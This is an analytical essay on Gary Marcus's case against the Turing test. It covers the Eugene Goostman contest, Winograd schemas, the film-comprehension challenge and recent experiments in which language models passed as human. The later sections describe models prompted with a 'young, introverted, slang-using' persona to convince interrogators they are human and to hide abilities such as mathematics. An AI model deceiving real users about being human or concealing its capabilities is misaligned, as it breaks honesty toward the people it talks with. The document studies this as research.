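# Gary Marcus's case against the Turing test as evidence of machine intelligence

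## The Turing test and the chatbot that won in 2014

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with unseen partners and tries to tell the machine from the human. Philosophers have argued over it ever since, and programmers have entered chatbots in contests modelled on it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, was teaching at New York University in 2014. Since at least that year, he has argued that passing the Turing test shows how easy people are to fool, not that a machine is intelligent.

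A contest in London in June 2014 prompted Marcus's argument. The organisers announced afterwards that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman was the first program to pass the Turing test. Whether it had passed depends on what Turing required, and his paper is less definite about that than the announcement was.

### Turing's game and the 30% mark

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from a parlour game for three. An interrogator communicates only by typed messages with a man and a woman in another room, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. He proposed this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

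Most later versions drop the man and the woman. In the three-party test, the interrogator talks to a human and a machine at the same time and has to say which is the human. In the two-party test, the interrogator talks to one partner and has to say whether it is a human or a machine. The partners being judged are called witnesses.

Turing introduced a percentage and a time limit only after his opening question, when he stated his own beliefs before answering objections. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so he was predicting machines that interrogators would still identify correctly more often than not.

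Contest organisers turned Turing's prediction about 70% right identifications into a pass mark of 30% wrong ones. A report on the 2008 *AISB Symposium on the Turing Test*, held alongside an annual chatbot competition called the Loebner Prize, already gave the criterion of success as at least 30% wrong identifications and traced it to Turing's prediction. In its account of the 2014 event, Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals, wrongly presented the figure as Turing's own proposal for when to call a machine "thinking". The word "test" also comes largely from other people. Whitby's *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* pointed out that Turing was careful to write of a "game".

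Turing also gave a sample of the conversation he had in mind. An interrogator asks a witness about a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness says it wouldn't scan. The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day," which would scan, but the witness says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the interrogator objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the witness replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing thought that answers as "satisfactory and sustained" as these would be hard to dismiss as a simple trick.

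### Eugene Goostman at the Royal Society

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, and Huma Shah, who had written her doctorate on practical Turing tests, ran the 2014 contest for the University of Reading at the Royal Society on 6 and 7 June. In *Can machines think?*, Warwick and Shah (2015) describe a contest with 30 judges, 30 hidden people and five programs. In each game, a judge used a split screen to chat with a person and a program at the same time, and had five minutes to type whatever they liked. The judge then marked each partner as human, machine or "unsure". Every judge met every program once, so Goostman played 30 games.

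The University of Reading's press release, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), attributed to Turing the rule that a program passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time. It said Goostman had "managed to convince 33% of the human judges", and Warwick predicted that the milestone would "go down in history as one of the most exciting". Goostman passed by a single judge, since ten of 30 failed to identify it and nine would have made exactly 30%. The result was also only a small improvement on the program's earlier scores, which Shah's *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* (2014) gives as 25% in 2008 and 29% in 2012.

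The detailed results, published a year later, do not support the word "convince". Of the ten judges, six marked Goostman as human and four marked it "unsure". The marks Warwick and Shah report for its 30 games add up as follows.

| | Person marked human | Person marked unsure | Person marked machine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goostman marked human | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Goostman marked unsure | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
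| Goostman marked machine | 17 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 23 | 2 | 5 | 30 |

Judges marked the hidden person as human in 23 games and marked Goostman as human in six. In four of those six, the judge marked both partners as human, although the organisers had told the judges that one was a machine. A judge picked the program over the person as the human in only two games, and that choice is what the three-party test is about.

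The program's limited success came from its invented character and its evasive answers. Its developers, led by Vladimir Veselov, presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. Veselov said in the press release that the boy could claim to know anything, but that his age made it reasonable for him not to know everything.

Marcus had tried an earlier version of Goostman, and he read out part of the exchange on American public radio that June, in NPR's *Moving Beyond The Turing Test To Judge Artificial Intelligence*. When he asked whether it read the New Yorker, it replied that it read so many books it could not remember which. When he typed that it reminded him of Sarah Palin, the American politician, it answered that Sarah was a robot, like many other so-called people, and called for foiling "these talking trash cans". Marcus granted that the line sounds clever, and like a 13-year-old,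 if you see it only once, but he complained that the program keeps repeating the same jokes. The contest transcripts support his complaint. One judge, who asked for a favourite Jim Carrey film and got the same joke with Carrey as the robot, marked Goostman as human.

Plain questions exposed the program faster. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, tried an online version just after the announcement and published the result as *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman”*. He asked which is bigger, a shoebox or Mount Everest. The program replied that it could not "make a choice right now" and that it had forgotten to ask where he was from. Asked how many legs a camel has, it answered "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?", and it gave the same answer for an ant. The line about forgetting to ask appears word for word in four of the ten transcripts in which Goostman escaped detection.

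These techniques were about fifty years old. In *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), the Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber traced them to ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by repeating the user's sentences back with the pronouns changed and occasionally adding a stock phrase. People found it extremely convincing. The tendency to credit a simple program with understanding because its replies sound human is now called the ELIZA effect.

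It is less clear than critics supposed how much the teenage persona helped. Slate (2014) argued that the program lowered the judges' expectations of a coherent conversation by saying it was young and foreign. But in most of the ten transcripts it never gave its age, and of the six judges who marked it human, two are recorded as guessing it was a teenager and two as guessing it was an adult. Warwick and Shah put more weight on its habit of asking questions. The hidden human participants often gave short, dull answers, while Goostman kept the conversation going, and it tended to do worse against judges who stayed in control of the exchange.

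### Marcus's argument

In a 2014 essay for the New Yorker, Marcus wrote that Goostman's victory revealed "the ease with which we can fool others". He quoted the essay at length a decade later in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*.

The judges had little conversation to go on. They had five minutes to chat with both partners, and the system was slow. One of the judges, the computer scientist Luke Hunsberger, told Shieber that a judge might average only four or five rounds of chat with each partner. In the ten published games, the judges sent Goostman between four and nine messages.

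In such a short conversation, dodging a question can work as well as answering it. Marcus's essay cited a postmortem of Goostman's 2012 performance that listed its "ploys": changing the subject, asking a question back and adding humour. He later argued more generally, in Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*, that the game rewards deception from the outset, because a machine has to lie to win if a judge asks about its feelings.

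Marcus also holds that people "over-attribute intelligence to systems that mimic human mannerisms". This is the ELIZA effect, and he sees it in people's reactions to chatbots from ELIZA to Goostman.

Together, these points explain a pass without assuming that the machine is intelligent, so the verdict is mostly evidence about the judges. When the NPR host wondered whether a third of people were more gullible, Marcus agreed that the test "is kind of a gullibility test".

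The argument can support two conclusions, and it matters which one is meant. The weak claim is that passing the Turing test does not prove that a machine is intelligent. A single program that passes without intelligence establishes it, and few people dispute it. The strong claim is that passing is hardly evidence of intelligence at all, and this takes more to show. A pass counts as evidence to the extent that intelligent machines are more likely to pass than unintelligent ones, that is, to the extent that the ratio

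P(pass | intelligent) / P(pass | not intelligent)

is greater than one. For the weak claim, the lower probability only has to be above zero. For the strong claim the ratio has to be close to one, so that unintelligent programs pass nearly as often as intelligent ones would.

Goostman's result cannot show that by itself. The other four programs in the contest scored between 7% and 27%, below the 30% mark, and the judges recognised the hidden people as human almost four times as often as they mistook Goostman for a human. The contest was bad, but its results still gave some indication of which partner was the person.

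Marcus's wording moves between the two claims. On NPR he called the result "a small sign of progress", though not towards machines that really understand us, and pointed out that Turing had never said a machine reaching the level he had forecast must be intelligent. That is close to the weak claim. Marcus later made the strong claim, that the test is one of human gullibility and "not a test of intelligence". Asked on NPR what the test was still good for, he said it got people thinking about machines like the one in the film *Her*, a conversational companion that follows its owner around. He did not expect such machines within 20 years, and thought they might take 40 or 50. The 20 years run until 2034, but Marcus has since acknowledged "great progress in human mimicry".

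Marcus credits this diagnosis to Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, two AI researchers who argued in 1995 that passing the test was not a sensible goal for the field. *Turing Test Considered Harmful* objects to the test as an experiment because it succeeds when the judge finds no difference. That result could mean that the machine is intelligent or that the judge did not ask sufficiently telling questions, and the game cannot settle which. Hayes and Ford had watched the Loebner contest turn into a test of how well people can pick out mechanical imposters. They called a winning program "an artificial con artist" because it would have to hide its inhuman talents and fake human faults.

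That is most of Marcus's case, nineteen years early, but there is a difference. Hayes and Ford thought the test so difficult that nobody who named it as an immediate research goal would be taken seriously. Marcus thinks it too easy to game. (They also got the forecast wrong, giving Turing a ten-minute limit and a machine that succeeds 70% of the time.)

### The organisers' defence, and a harder test

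Warwick replied to his critics within days in *How the Turing Test was passed…and why it matters* (Warwick, 2014). He accepted that a longer conversation would give judges more to go on, but said the five-minute limit came from Turing. He denied that posing as a boy was cheating, because nobody had told the judges to expect a teenager and Turing never required a machine to pose as an adult. He also wrote that "We should not overstate the results", since two thirds of the judges had not been fooled. This was much more cautious than the press release. Warwick and Shah later added that people, especially politicians, also dodge questions.

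Turing's own remarks support the choice of judges. Warwick and Shah (2016), in *The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities*, quote him in 1952 describing a jury "who should not be expert about machines", a "considerable portion" of which had to be taken in by the pretence. A third of a jury might count as a considerable portion, but it is harder to justify a fixed threshold of 30% from that phrase. In an interview that Cambridge University Press published in 2016, Shah conceded that the result rested on a single statement of Turing's, read out of context, and that machines able to play his game satisfactorily did not yet exist.

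The two sides largely agree that the game reveals human gullibility. In *Into the Intro*, Shah and Warwick (2016) list "even our gullibility" among the things the game gives insight into, and Warwick saw a practical use in that because online fraud works by the same means. They want to keep measuring how people are fooled, while Marcus sees people's gullibility as the reason to stop treating the game as a measure of machine intelligence.

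A more damaging reply came from people who were as unimpressed by Goostman as Marcus was. For Shieber, Turing's test is open-ended and wide-ranging, and a program passes only when judges can do no better than chance. A contest with a few rounds of chat and a 30% mark is a different and much easier test, which ELIZA had arguably passed already. Aaronson pointed to the sonnet dialogue as the level of conversation Turing had in mind. Even Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had taken the side of the machines in a $20,000 bet on whether one would pass by 2029, declined congratulations and called the claim premature. French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, had argued that a rigorous version would defeat any computer that had not experienced the world as humans do, because the right questions would draw out the associations that a person builds up over a lifetime.

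If they are right, Goostman discredits the contest but not the Turing test. Marcus can't easily disagree, because he too called the 30% mark a "foolish reading" of Turing, and a program that never passed the real test is no counterexample to it. He also conceded that the illusion is "fleeting". In his view, the misdirection becomes obvious to anyone who knows how such a program works, and the judges would soon have found Goostman out. But if informed judges reliably catch unintelligent programs, passing a test with such judges would be good evidence of intelligence. The 2014 case therefore supports the weak claim, at least for short tests with lay judges, and leaves the strong claim open for longer and better tests.

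In 2014, Marcus wanted to replace the Turing test, rather than lengthen it, with one in which a machine watches a television programme and answers questions about it. A decade later, he wrote that he "still wouldn't care all that much" about the Turing test if the bar were higher.

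## The tests Marcus and others proposed instead

At the end of the 2014 essay, Marcus proposed a replacement he called the comprehension challenge. Questions could be about "any arbitrary TV program or YouTube video". He gave two sample questions, which he later repeated in Scientific American. One was why Russia invaded Crimea, and the other, about the crime series Breaking Bad, was "Why did Walter White consider taking a hit out on Jessie?"

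Marcus explained on NPR that to follow an episode, a program would have to build up ideas over time about what each character does, what motivates them and what the conflict is. Jokes and changes of subject would not help it, and it would not have to pretend to be a person. He thought getting machines to that point "would be real progress in AI".

### The Austin workshop

Francesca Rossi, then president of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence, read the proposal and suggested that she and Marcus carry it out. They recruited Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. The three began by looking for one test to replace Turing's, but soon decided that they needed several. Marcus compared intelligence to athletic ability, which no single event can measure.

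In January 2015, Marcus and his co-organisers gathered about 50 researchers in Austin, Texas, for a one-day workshop called "Beyond the Turing Test". Doug Lenat, who ran the AI company Cycorp, told the magazine Nautilus that the Turing test "only tests one narrow sliver of human intelligence". A machine can be excellent at one task and useless at others, as IBM's quiz-playing program Watson was. The group agreed unanimously that different kinds of intelligence need different tests. Marcus said that everyone in the room considered the Turing test illegitimate, which is unsurprising because the organisers had invited the speakers to discuss replacing it.

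According to the announcement quoted in io9's *Leading AI Experts Are Gathering To Improve The Turing Test*, the organisers wanted to start with two events, the comprehension challenge and a contest in resolving ambiguous pronouns. Jia You (2015) reported in *Science* that they hoped to settle on three to five competitions and hold trial runs by early 2016. "If we don't move fast, it won't happen," Veloso said. The pronoun contest took place once, in 2016, and the comprehension challenge has never taken place in full.

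The workshop also led to a special issue of AI Magazine. In its editorial, *Beyond the Turing Test*, Marcus, Rossi and Veloso (2016) wrote that no one test could measure intelligence definitively. They added that the Turing test, at least as people usually run it, is arguably not a measure of "anything especially correlated with intelligence".

### A game for writing the questions

In most comprehension tests, a curator picks the questions without explaining why. Paritosh and Marcus (2016), in *Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool*, wanted questions covering everything people would expect each other to learn or infer from a story. They imagined giving a program a spy thriller so new that nobody had posted a summary online. The program should be able to answer questions such as who leaked the secrets, why the protagonist flew to Moscow and whether the CIA director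 was good or evil.

To collect such questions, they designed a game for three people: a reader, a guesser and a judge. The reader and the judge have access to the story, which can also be a video, a podcast or a picture. The guesser doesn't, but tries to pass for someone who does.

1. The game picks either the reader or the guesser at random to write a question. Both of them answer it separately.
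2. The judge sees the two answers without names and says which came from the reader.
3. The judge scores a point for picking the reader. The player whom the judge picks, rightly or wrongly, also scores a point. The reader earns nothing for asking a question that the guesser could answer from general knowledge or from earlier rounds.
4. The question and the answers go up on a whiteboard that all three can see.

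Paritosh and Marcus illustrate the game with a six-word story that people often credit to Ernest Hemingway: "For sale: baby shoes, never worn." The guesser starts by asking whether it is a happy story. The reader answers no and the guesser answers yes, so the judge can easily tell them apart. When asked what is for sale, the reader says shoes and the guesser says jewelry. The guesser then knows about the shoes, but when asked when they were worn, the guesser says "once" and the reader says "never", so the judge can still tell them apart. But when asked how many characters the story has, everyone says one, and the judge learns nothing.

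The guesser learns more about the story as the whiteboard fills. The game stops when no new question helps the judge do better than chance. By then, Paritosh and Marcus argue, reading the whiteboard should give someone about as good an understanding as reading the story. To create the test for a machine, organisers would run the game many times on the same story, pool the questions, and remove duplicates and bad ones. The test's difficulty depends on who played, so a game among seven-year-olds would produce a different test from a game among doctors.

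The design borrows from Turing's game, but here a person does the pretending, and only to find out which questions require having seen the story. The stopping rule also shows a weakness in any such test. If a guesser with enough notes can pass for someone who has seen the story, so can a machine that has read reviews and plot summaries. The test therefore only works with new material.

Paritosh and Marcus also conceded that the Turing test might "in principle" measure how well a machine understands a story. They blamed its failure in practice on short contests and evasive programs. Their position is closer to the weak claim than the editorial in the same issue is.

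### Winograd schemas

The pronoun contest was further along, because the computer scientist Hector Levesque had proposed it in 2010, well before Eugene Goostman's win. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern give this example: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." A program has to say whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase, and people see at once that it means the trophy. If "big" is replaced with "small", the answer becomes the suitcase.

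A sentence like this is called a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, an AI researcher who used an early example in his 1972 thesis. Changing one word reverses the answer, so a program can't succeed by always choosing the nearest noun. Levesque and colleagues thought that searching a large body of text wouldn't help much either, and that doing better than guessing required working out what was happening in the sentence. Marcus agreed, and his 2016 paper with Paritosh described a schema as a question that could in principle be "reliably answered only by a system that has some commonsense knowledge".

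Nuance Communications, a speech-recognition company, offered $25,000 to the first program to pass the Winograd Schema Challenge. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that four teams entered six programs in 2016. The best score on the 60 questions was 58%, after the organisers corrected a punctuation problem in the input. Without the correction, no program scored more than 48%. People had scored above 90% on the same questions.

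The 58% was scored in the first of the contest's two rounds, which used ordinary ambiguous pronouns, mostly from published texts, though it is often taken for a score on Winograd schemas. In one question, a donkey wishes that a wart on its leg would disappear, "and it did", and the program has to identify "it" as the wart. A program needed 90% to reach the second round, which had the real schemas. None did, so the organisers never held that round. Nuance later stopped sponsoring the contest and withdrew the prize, according to the website Commonsense Reasoning.

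Language models passed 90% three years later. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces the progress on a standard set of 273 schema sentences. The best score rose from 72.5% in May 2019 to 90.1% that November. The successful systems had learned from huge amounts of text, and their developers had then trained them further on similar pronoun questions.

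Marcus was one of the paper's five authors, along with Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped to create the test. They concluded that the models had beaten it without acquiring reliable common sense. The models succeeded partly because some questions were flawed. Word association is enough to answer 37 of the 273, such as one about whether a fallen tree or a damaged roof has to be "repaired". Other researchers had found that scores dropped significantly once they tightened the marking, removed such clues and allowed for what the models might have picked up from their training text. Marcus and his co-authors thought the larger mistake was to assume that a machine must use common sense to resolve these pronouns because people do.

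The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this in February 2011, when he emailed Davis that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this one narrow problem without getting any closer to understanding language. The language researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably solve it. Vid Kocijan, the paper's first author, was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

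The case for calling it a hollow victory is incomplete, though. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that the study finding the drop in scores tested models trained specifically on labelled examples. It did not test newer models that succeed without such training, which are harder to dismiss as good at only one kind of puzzle.

For future tests, the paper recommended giving a machine a long document and asking it free-form questions that call for free-form answers, which is close to the comprehension challenge. The paper admitted that marking the answers would be difficult, and that if explanations had been required from the start, it would probably have been about that problem instead.

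### School exams and furniture

In Austin, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence suggested testing machines with schoolchildren's science exams. When Scientific American described the idea, the institute's program Aristo was averaging 75% on fourth-grade multiple-choice questions without diagrams, and no program could get above 60% on an eighth-grade test. In 2019 the institute reported that Aristo had scored over 90% on eighth-grade multiple-choice questions without diagrams.

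Charles Ortiz of Nuance proposed a construction challenge, nicknamed the "IKEA Challenge". A robot would build something from a pile of parts, following spoken, written and illustrated instructions, and then explain what it had done. Ortiz could not see how anyone would game it, but it was slow and cumbersome to run, and it does not seem to have become a public contest.

### Can machines follow a film yet?

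In 2025 Marcus wrote that nobody had ever fully implemented the comprehension challenge. Writing the questions would take a lot of work, and people might have to mark the answers by hand. The organisers would have to keep replacing the questions, since analyses of a popular show appear online within hours, and keep the material secure so that the machine, like a first-time viewer, would not have seen it before. He guessed the challenge might cost $25 million or $50 million. He was willing to bet that if someone built it, "no current system would come close to human performance".

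He granted that systems like Google's Gemini could do some of this, but said they often made things up. He doubted they could take in a full episode of The Simpsons, let alone follow four seasons of the drama Succession and explain who was lying to whom.

Some readers thought AI had already met the challenge. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, a post about image generators, someone who is evidently Marcus asked whether "my 2014 comprehension challenge" had been solved and answered "of course not". Others replied that any leading model could answer questions from a transcript, and that YouTube already had a button for asking Gemini about a video. Another commenter objected that a model could repeat what fans had written about Walter White, and that a script leaves out whatever the actors convey without words.

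Researchers have since built partial versions. *SagaQA* (2026) tests whether models can connect several pieces of a television series' story, and *DramaVQA* (2026) tests detailed understanding of very long dramas. Results from similar tests mostly support Marcus on understanding stories. In *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions about film narrative. The best system that used both sound and pictures scored 61.1%, well below people, and many vision-language models were close to guessing. Multiple choice is easier than the open questions Marcus wanted, and people have written a great deal about popular films, both of which should have raised the models' scores.

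*Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (2026) reports a similar figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from the year of Marcus's wager. It answered 61.2% of 129 questions about 20 television episodes correctly, but got every question right for only one episode. With five to eight questions per episode, one perfect score in 20 is about what to expect from a system that gets each question right 61% of the time, independently. By the same calculation, a viewer who got 95% of the questions right would have perfect scores on about 14 episodes.

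Memory for long videos has improved much more. In *4DMemory* (2026), a test of long-term memory, nine of twelve models scored above 85% on single television episodes, and seven scored above 95% on entire series. Marcus's doubt about whether a system could take in a whole episode is therefore out of date. But the scores are erratic. GPT-5.6 got 88% on episodes and 12.5% on entire series, while Seed-2.1 got 22% and 100%. The test had only 24 items on entire series. Such reversals also suggest that the results depend heavily on how each system stores and looks up the video. Remembering what happened is also easier than explaining why a character lied.

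Marcus has also made film comprehension part of two public bets. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* (2022), he offered to bet Musk $100,000 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as flexible and reliable as a person, would not arrive by 2029. He listed five things that AI would still be unable to do, and Musk would win if it could do at least three. The first was to watch a film and say accurately what is going on, which Marcus identified as his 2014 challenge. Others matched his stake and the offer grew to $500,000, but a week later Musk had not replied.

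Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a bet with Marcus. They published the terms on 30 December 2024, listing ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice.

### Has Marcus moved the goalposts?

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten noted that current models easily handle questions Marcus had once used to show that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could not reason. The commenter wrote that saying this still doesn't count as reasoning "feels like moving goal posts". Marcus replied that publicly known examples make poor tests of general ability, because developers can train models on them.

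The charge is strongest for the Winograd schemas. Marcus had endorsed the view that only a system with some common sense could answer them reliably. When systems did so, he and his co-authors concluded that the test was flawed. At a 2012 conference, the computer scientist Craig Boutilier asked the test's designers whether a program's success would, by itself, convince them that it was intelligent, and by 2022 their answer was no.

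Their reasons for changing their minds included flaws that other researchers had measured and a failure that Hofstadter had predicted eight years in advance. Marcus had also promised little. He wrote in Scientific American that a machine able to pass both the schemas and a fourth-grade biology exam would bring us "closer" to machines that can integrate the medical literature. But the episode does count against his judgement, because he and other experts were wrong about which task required common sense. They could be wrong about films in the same way.

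The charge is much weaker for the comprehension challenge, which Marcus has kept in place for more than a decade.

| Year | What the machine has to do | What success would count for |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it | "Real progress in AI" |
| 2022 | Watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motivations | One of five tasks, with three needed for AGI |
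| 2024 | Watch an unseen film, follow the twists, know when to laugh, answer questions, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | One of ten tasks, with eight needed |

The film comprehension task has become more detailed but is recognisably the same, while the tasks listed with it have become harder. The 2024 bet also requires Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, so Marcus could still win even if AI mastered films. In June 2024 he also added a condition to the Musk offer that a single system must do all three tasks, which he presented as a clarification. These changes are consistent with his 2014 statement that film comprehension would be progress but not proof of intelligence.

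A better objection is that Marcus has been unlikely to lose, because nobody has built the test and he thinks building it would cost tens of millions of dollars. The bet with Brundage partly deals with this, because a panel of judges that both men accept can rule on the film task even if nobody builds the full challenge. The panel will decide whether AI could do each task by the end of 2027 with modest resources, which the terms put at around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

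## Language models pass the test, and Marcus replies

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then at the University of California San Diego, ran the best-known Turing tests of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a two-party test, in which each interrogator had five minutes with one witness. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays participants in research. Interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, the older GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22%, and real people 67%.

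Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to address the objection, for which they cite Marcus among others, that credulous judges might pass anything. If the interrogators had been guessing, ELIZA would also have scored about 50%.

GPT-4 passed in the sense that its score did not differ significantly from 50%. But people scored significantly higher than GPT-4, so the interrogators as a group could still tell the two apart to some extent. A two-party test can't settle whether interrogators can tell GPT-4 from a person, because an interrogator can call every witness human, or none of them.

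### The three-party test

Jones and Bergen released the results of a three-party test in 2025. The journal PNAS published them in May 2026, with a longer experiment added, as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 Prolific workers, who each played four rounds as interrogator and four as human witness. Games lasted up to five minutes, and the machine won if the interrogator picked it as the person.

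The language models played under two sets of instructions. The basic prompt told the model that it was about to take a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona prompt added a character to play: "a young person who is introverted, knowledgeable about internet culture, and uses slang". The table gives the win rates over 1,023 games.

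| Machine witness | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When the models used the persona, judges in both groups picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person significantly more often than chance. Only the online workers did the same for Meta's LLaMa, though the students did not reliably tell it from a person. In 2014, judges had picked Goostman over the hidden person in two games out of 30.

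These results also go well beyond Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time. Interrogators facing GPT-4.5 with its persona were right 27% of the time. Even without the persona, interrogators overall identified each model correctly just under 70% of the time, though the students did so slightly more than 70% of the time.

### Beaten by ELIZA?

Marcus replied on Substack in 2025. He agreed that the new systems were better than an earlier generation, but thought the result was less impressive than it seemed. He credited the researcher Toby Ord with quickly noticing that details in the paper weakened its case. Marcus made several complaints about the experiment and repeated his older objection that even a convincing pass would measure human gullibility.

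Marcus's most striking complaint was that ChatGPT "straight from the box", without the persona, "gets beaten by ELIZA". This is true only of GPT-4o, which won 27 of its 125 games while ELIZA won 31 of 133, a gap of about two points that could easily be chance. GPT-4.5 without the persona scored 12 points higher than ELIZA. That difference was not significant in either group of participants separately, although a simple test on the pooled groups would make it barely significant (p ≈ 0.03, treating every game as independent). Neither model ever played ELIZA, since each machine's opponent was a person. The models were also not quite "straight from the box", because the basic prompt had already told them to pass as human.

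Even a tie with ELIZA is a problem for the test. GPT-4o can write working programs and summarise a legal contract, while ELIZA matches keywords. If two systems that different get the same score, the score without a persona is a very poor measure of what a system can do. This supports Marcus's strong claim more than his joke about ELIZA does.

### The persona prompt and Goostman's disguise

Marcus also objected that the models needed coaching, so the result was "still in no small part about the tricks". The prompt in the two-party test told GPT-4 to be "young and kind of sassy", to admit to not knowing much, and to be "pretty bad at math". *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) compares this persona to Goostman's, which was also young, cheeky and ignorant.

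However, Goostman's age excused the program's limitations, whereas GPT-4's prompt made it hide that it was far better at mathematics than the character it was playing. Hayes and Ford had foreseen this kind of concealment. In the three-party test, interrogators' judgments were among the most accurate when they picked a witness as human because the witness did not know something or made an error.

Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a prompt does not undermine the pass. Every AI system depends on instructions, including ELIZA, whose behaviour comes entirely from rules a person wrote. A language model with no prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave the same way without a prompt, and Jones and Bergen don't think this would change the conclusion.

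Jones and Bergen concede that the failures under the basic prompt matter, because the models knew what the game was and still could not work out how to behave. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the models can appear human but may be less able to "figure out what it would take" to do so. The researchers worked that out for them. They refined the 2024 prompt by studying transcripts and verdicts from an earlier experiment, and chose the 2025 persona after trying five prompts on seven models. Nobody coached the human witnesses, and Jones and Bergen allow that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if someone had also told them to play an introverted 19-year-old.

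Marcus is right that some of the credit belongs to the people who wrote the prompt. But the prompt supplies only a few lines of character description, and the model has to improvise the rest of the conversation in reply to whatever a stranger types. Goostman could not do that for long with its stock of jokes.

### Longer games and better judges

Marcus objected to the conditions, arguing that fooling many people some of the time "doesn't mean you could fool a trained judge for hours". The games were short, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes, so these interrogators had no more evidence than the judges of 2014.

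Jones and Bergen later tripled the length of the games to 15 minutes. In this added experiment, 205 Prolific workers played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa won 56%, so language models again passed the test. ELIZA's win rate fell to 17%.

Temtsin and colleagues point out that the margin was narrower than in the five-minute games, and ask whether it would disappear with more time. This is hard to judge because the model changed. LLaMa is the only language model that played both lengths, and its win rate among Prolific workers fell from 65% to 56%, a drop that could be due to chance. In the five-minute games, interrogators identified LLaMa more accurately when the conversation went on longer, but in the 15-minute games the number of messages made no difference.

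Temtsin and colleagues ran their own test without a time limit at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They also ran Turing's parlour game, in which a man imitates a woman, as the benchmark he originally described. They recruited interrogators from the university but excluded computer scientists and philosophers from the games with GPT-4-Turbo, in line with Turing's preference for lay judges. The interrogators distinguished the person from GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. They distinguished the woman from the man in only 16 of 37, which is no better than guessing.

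This is the best result for Marcus's side, and Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims of a pass are premature. They suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier passes. Their own data give that explanation little support. Time had no significant effect on accuracy, and the average game against the computer lasted about 14 minutes, slightly less than the games in which GPT-5 and LLaMa passed. (With only one wrong answer in the computer games, there was admittedly not much for time to explain.)

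The model and its instructions are more likely causes. GPT-4-Turbo is older than any model that passed the three-party test, and it was prompted to use "formal language", the opposite of the slang that worked in San Diego. Even in San Diego, GPT-4o lost about four games in five when it had no persona. The interrogators and human witnesses also belonged to the same university, so they had things in common to ask about. Jones and Bergen suspect that sharing a university helped their students, who did better than the online workers.

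In October 2026, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues published *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges, far more judges than in either study above. In most tests, the judge read a finished response or conversation and said whether a human or an AI had produced it. Judges labelled AI contributions to conversations as AI only 47% of the time.

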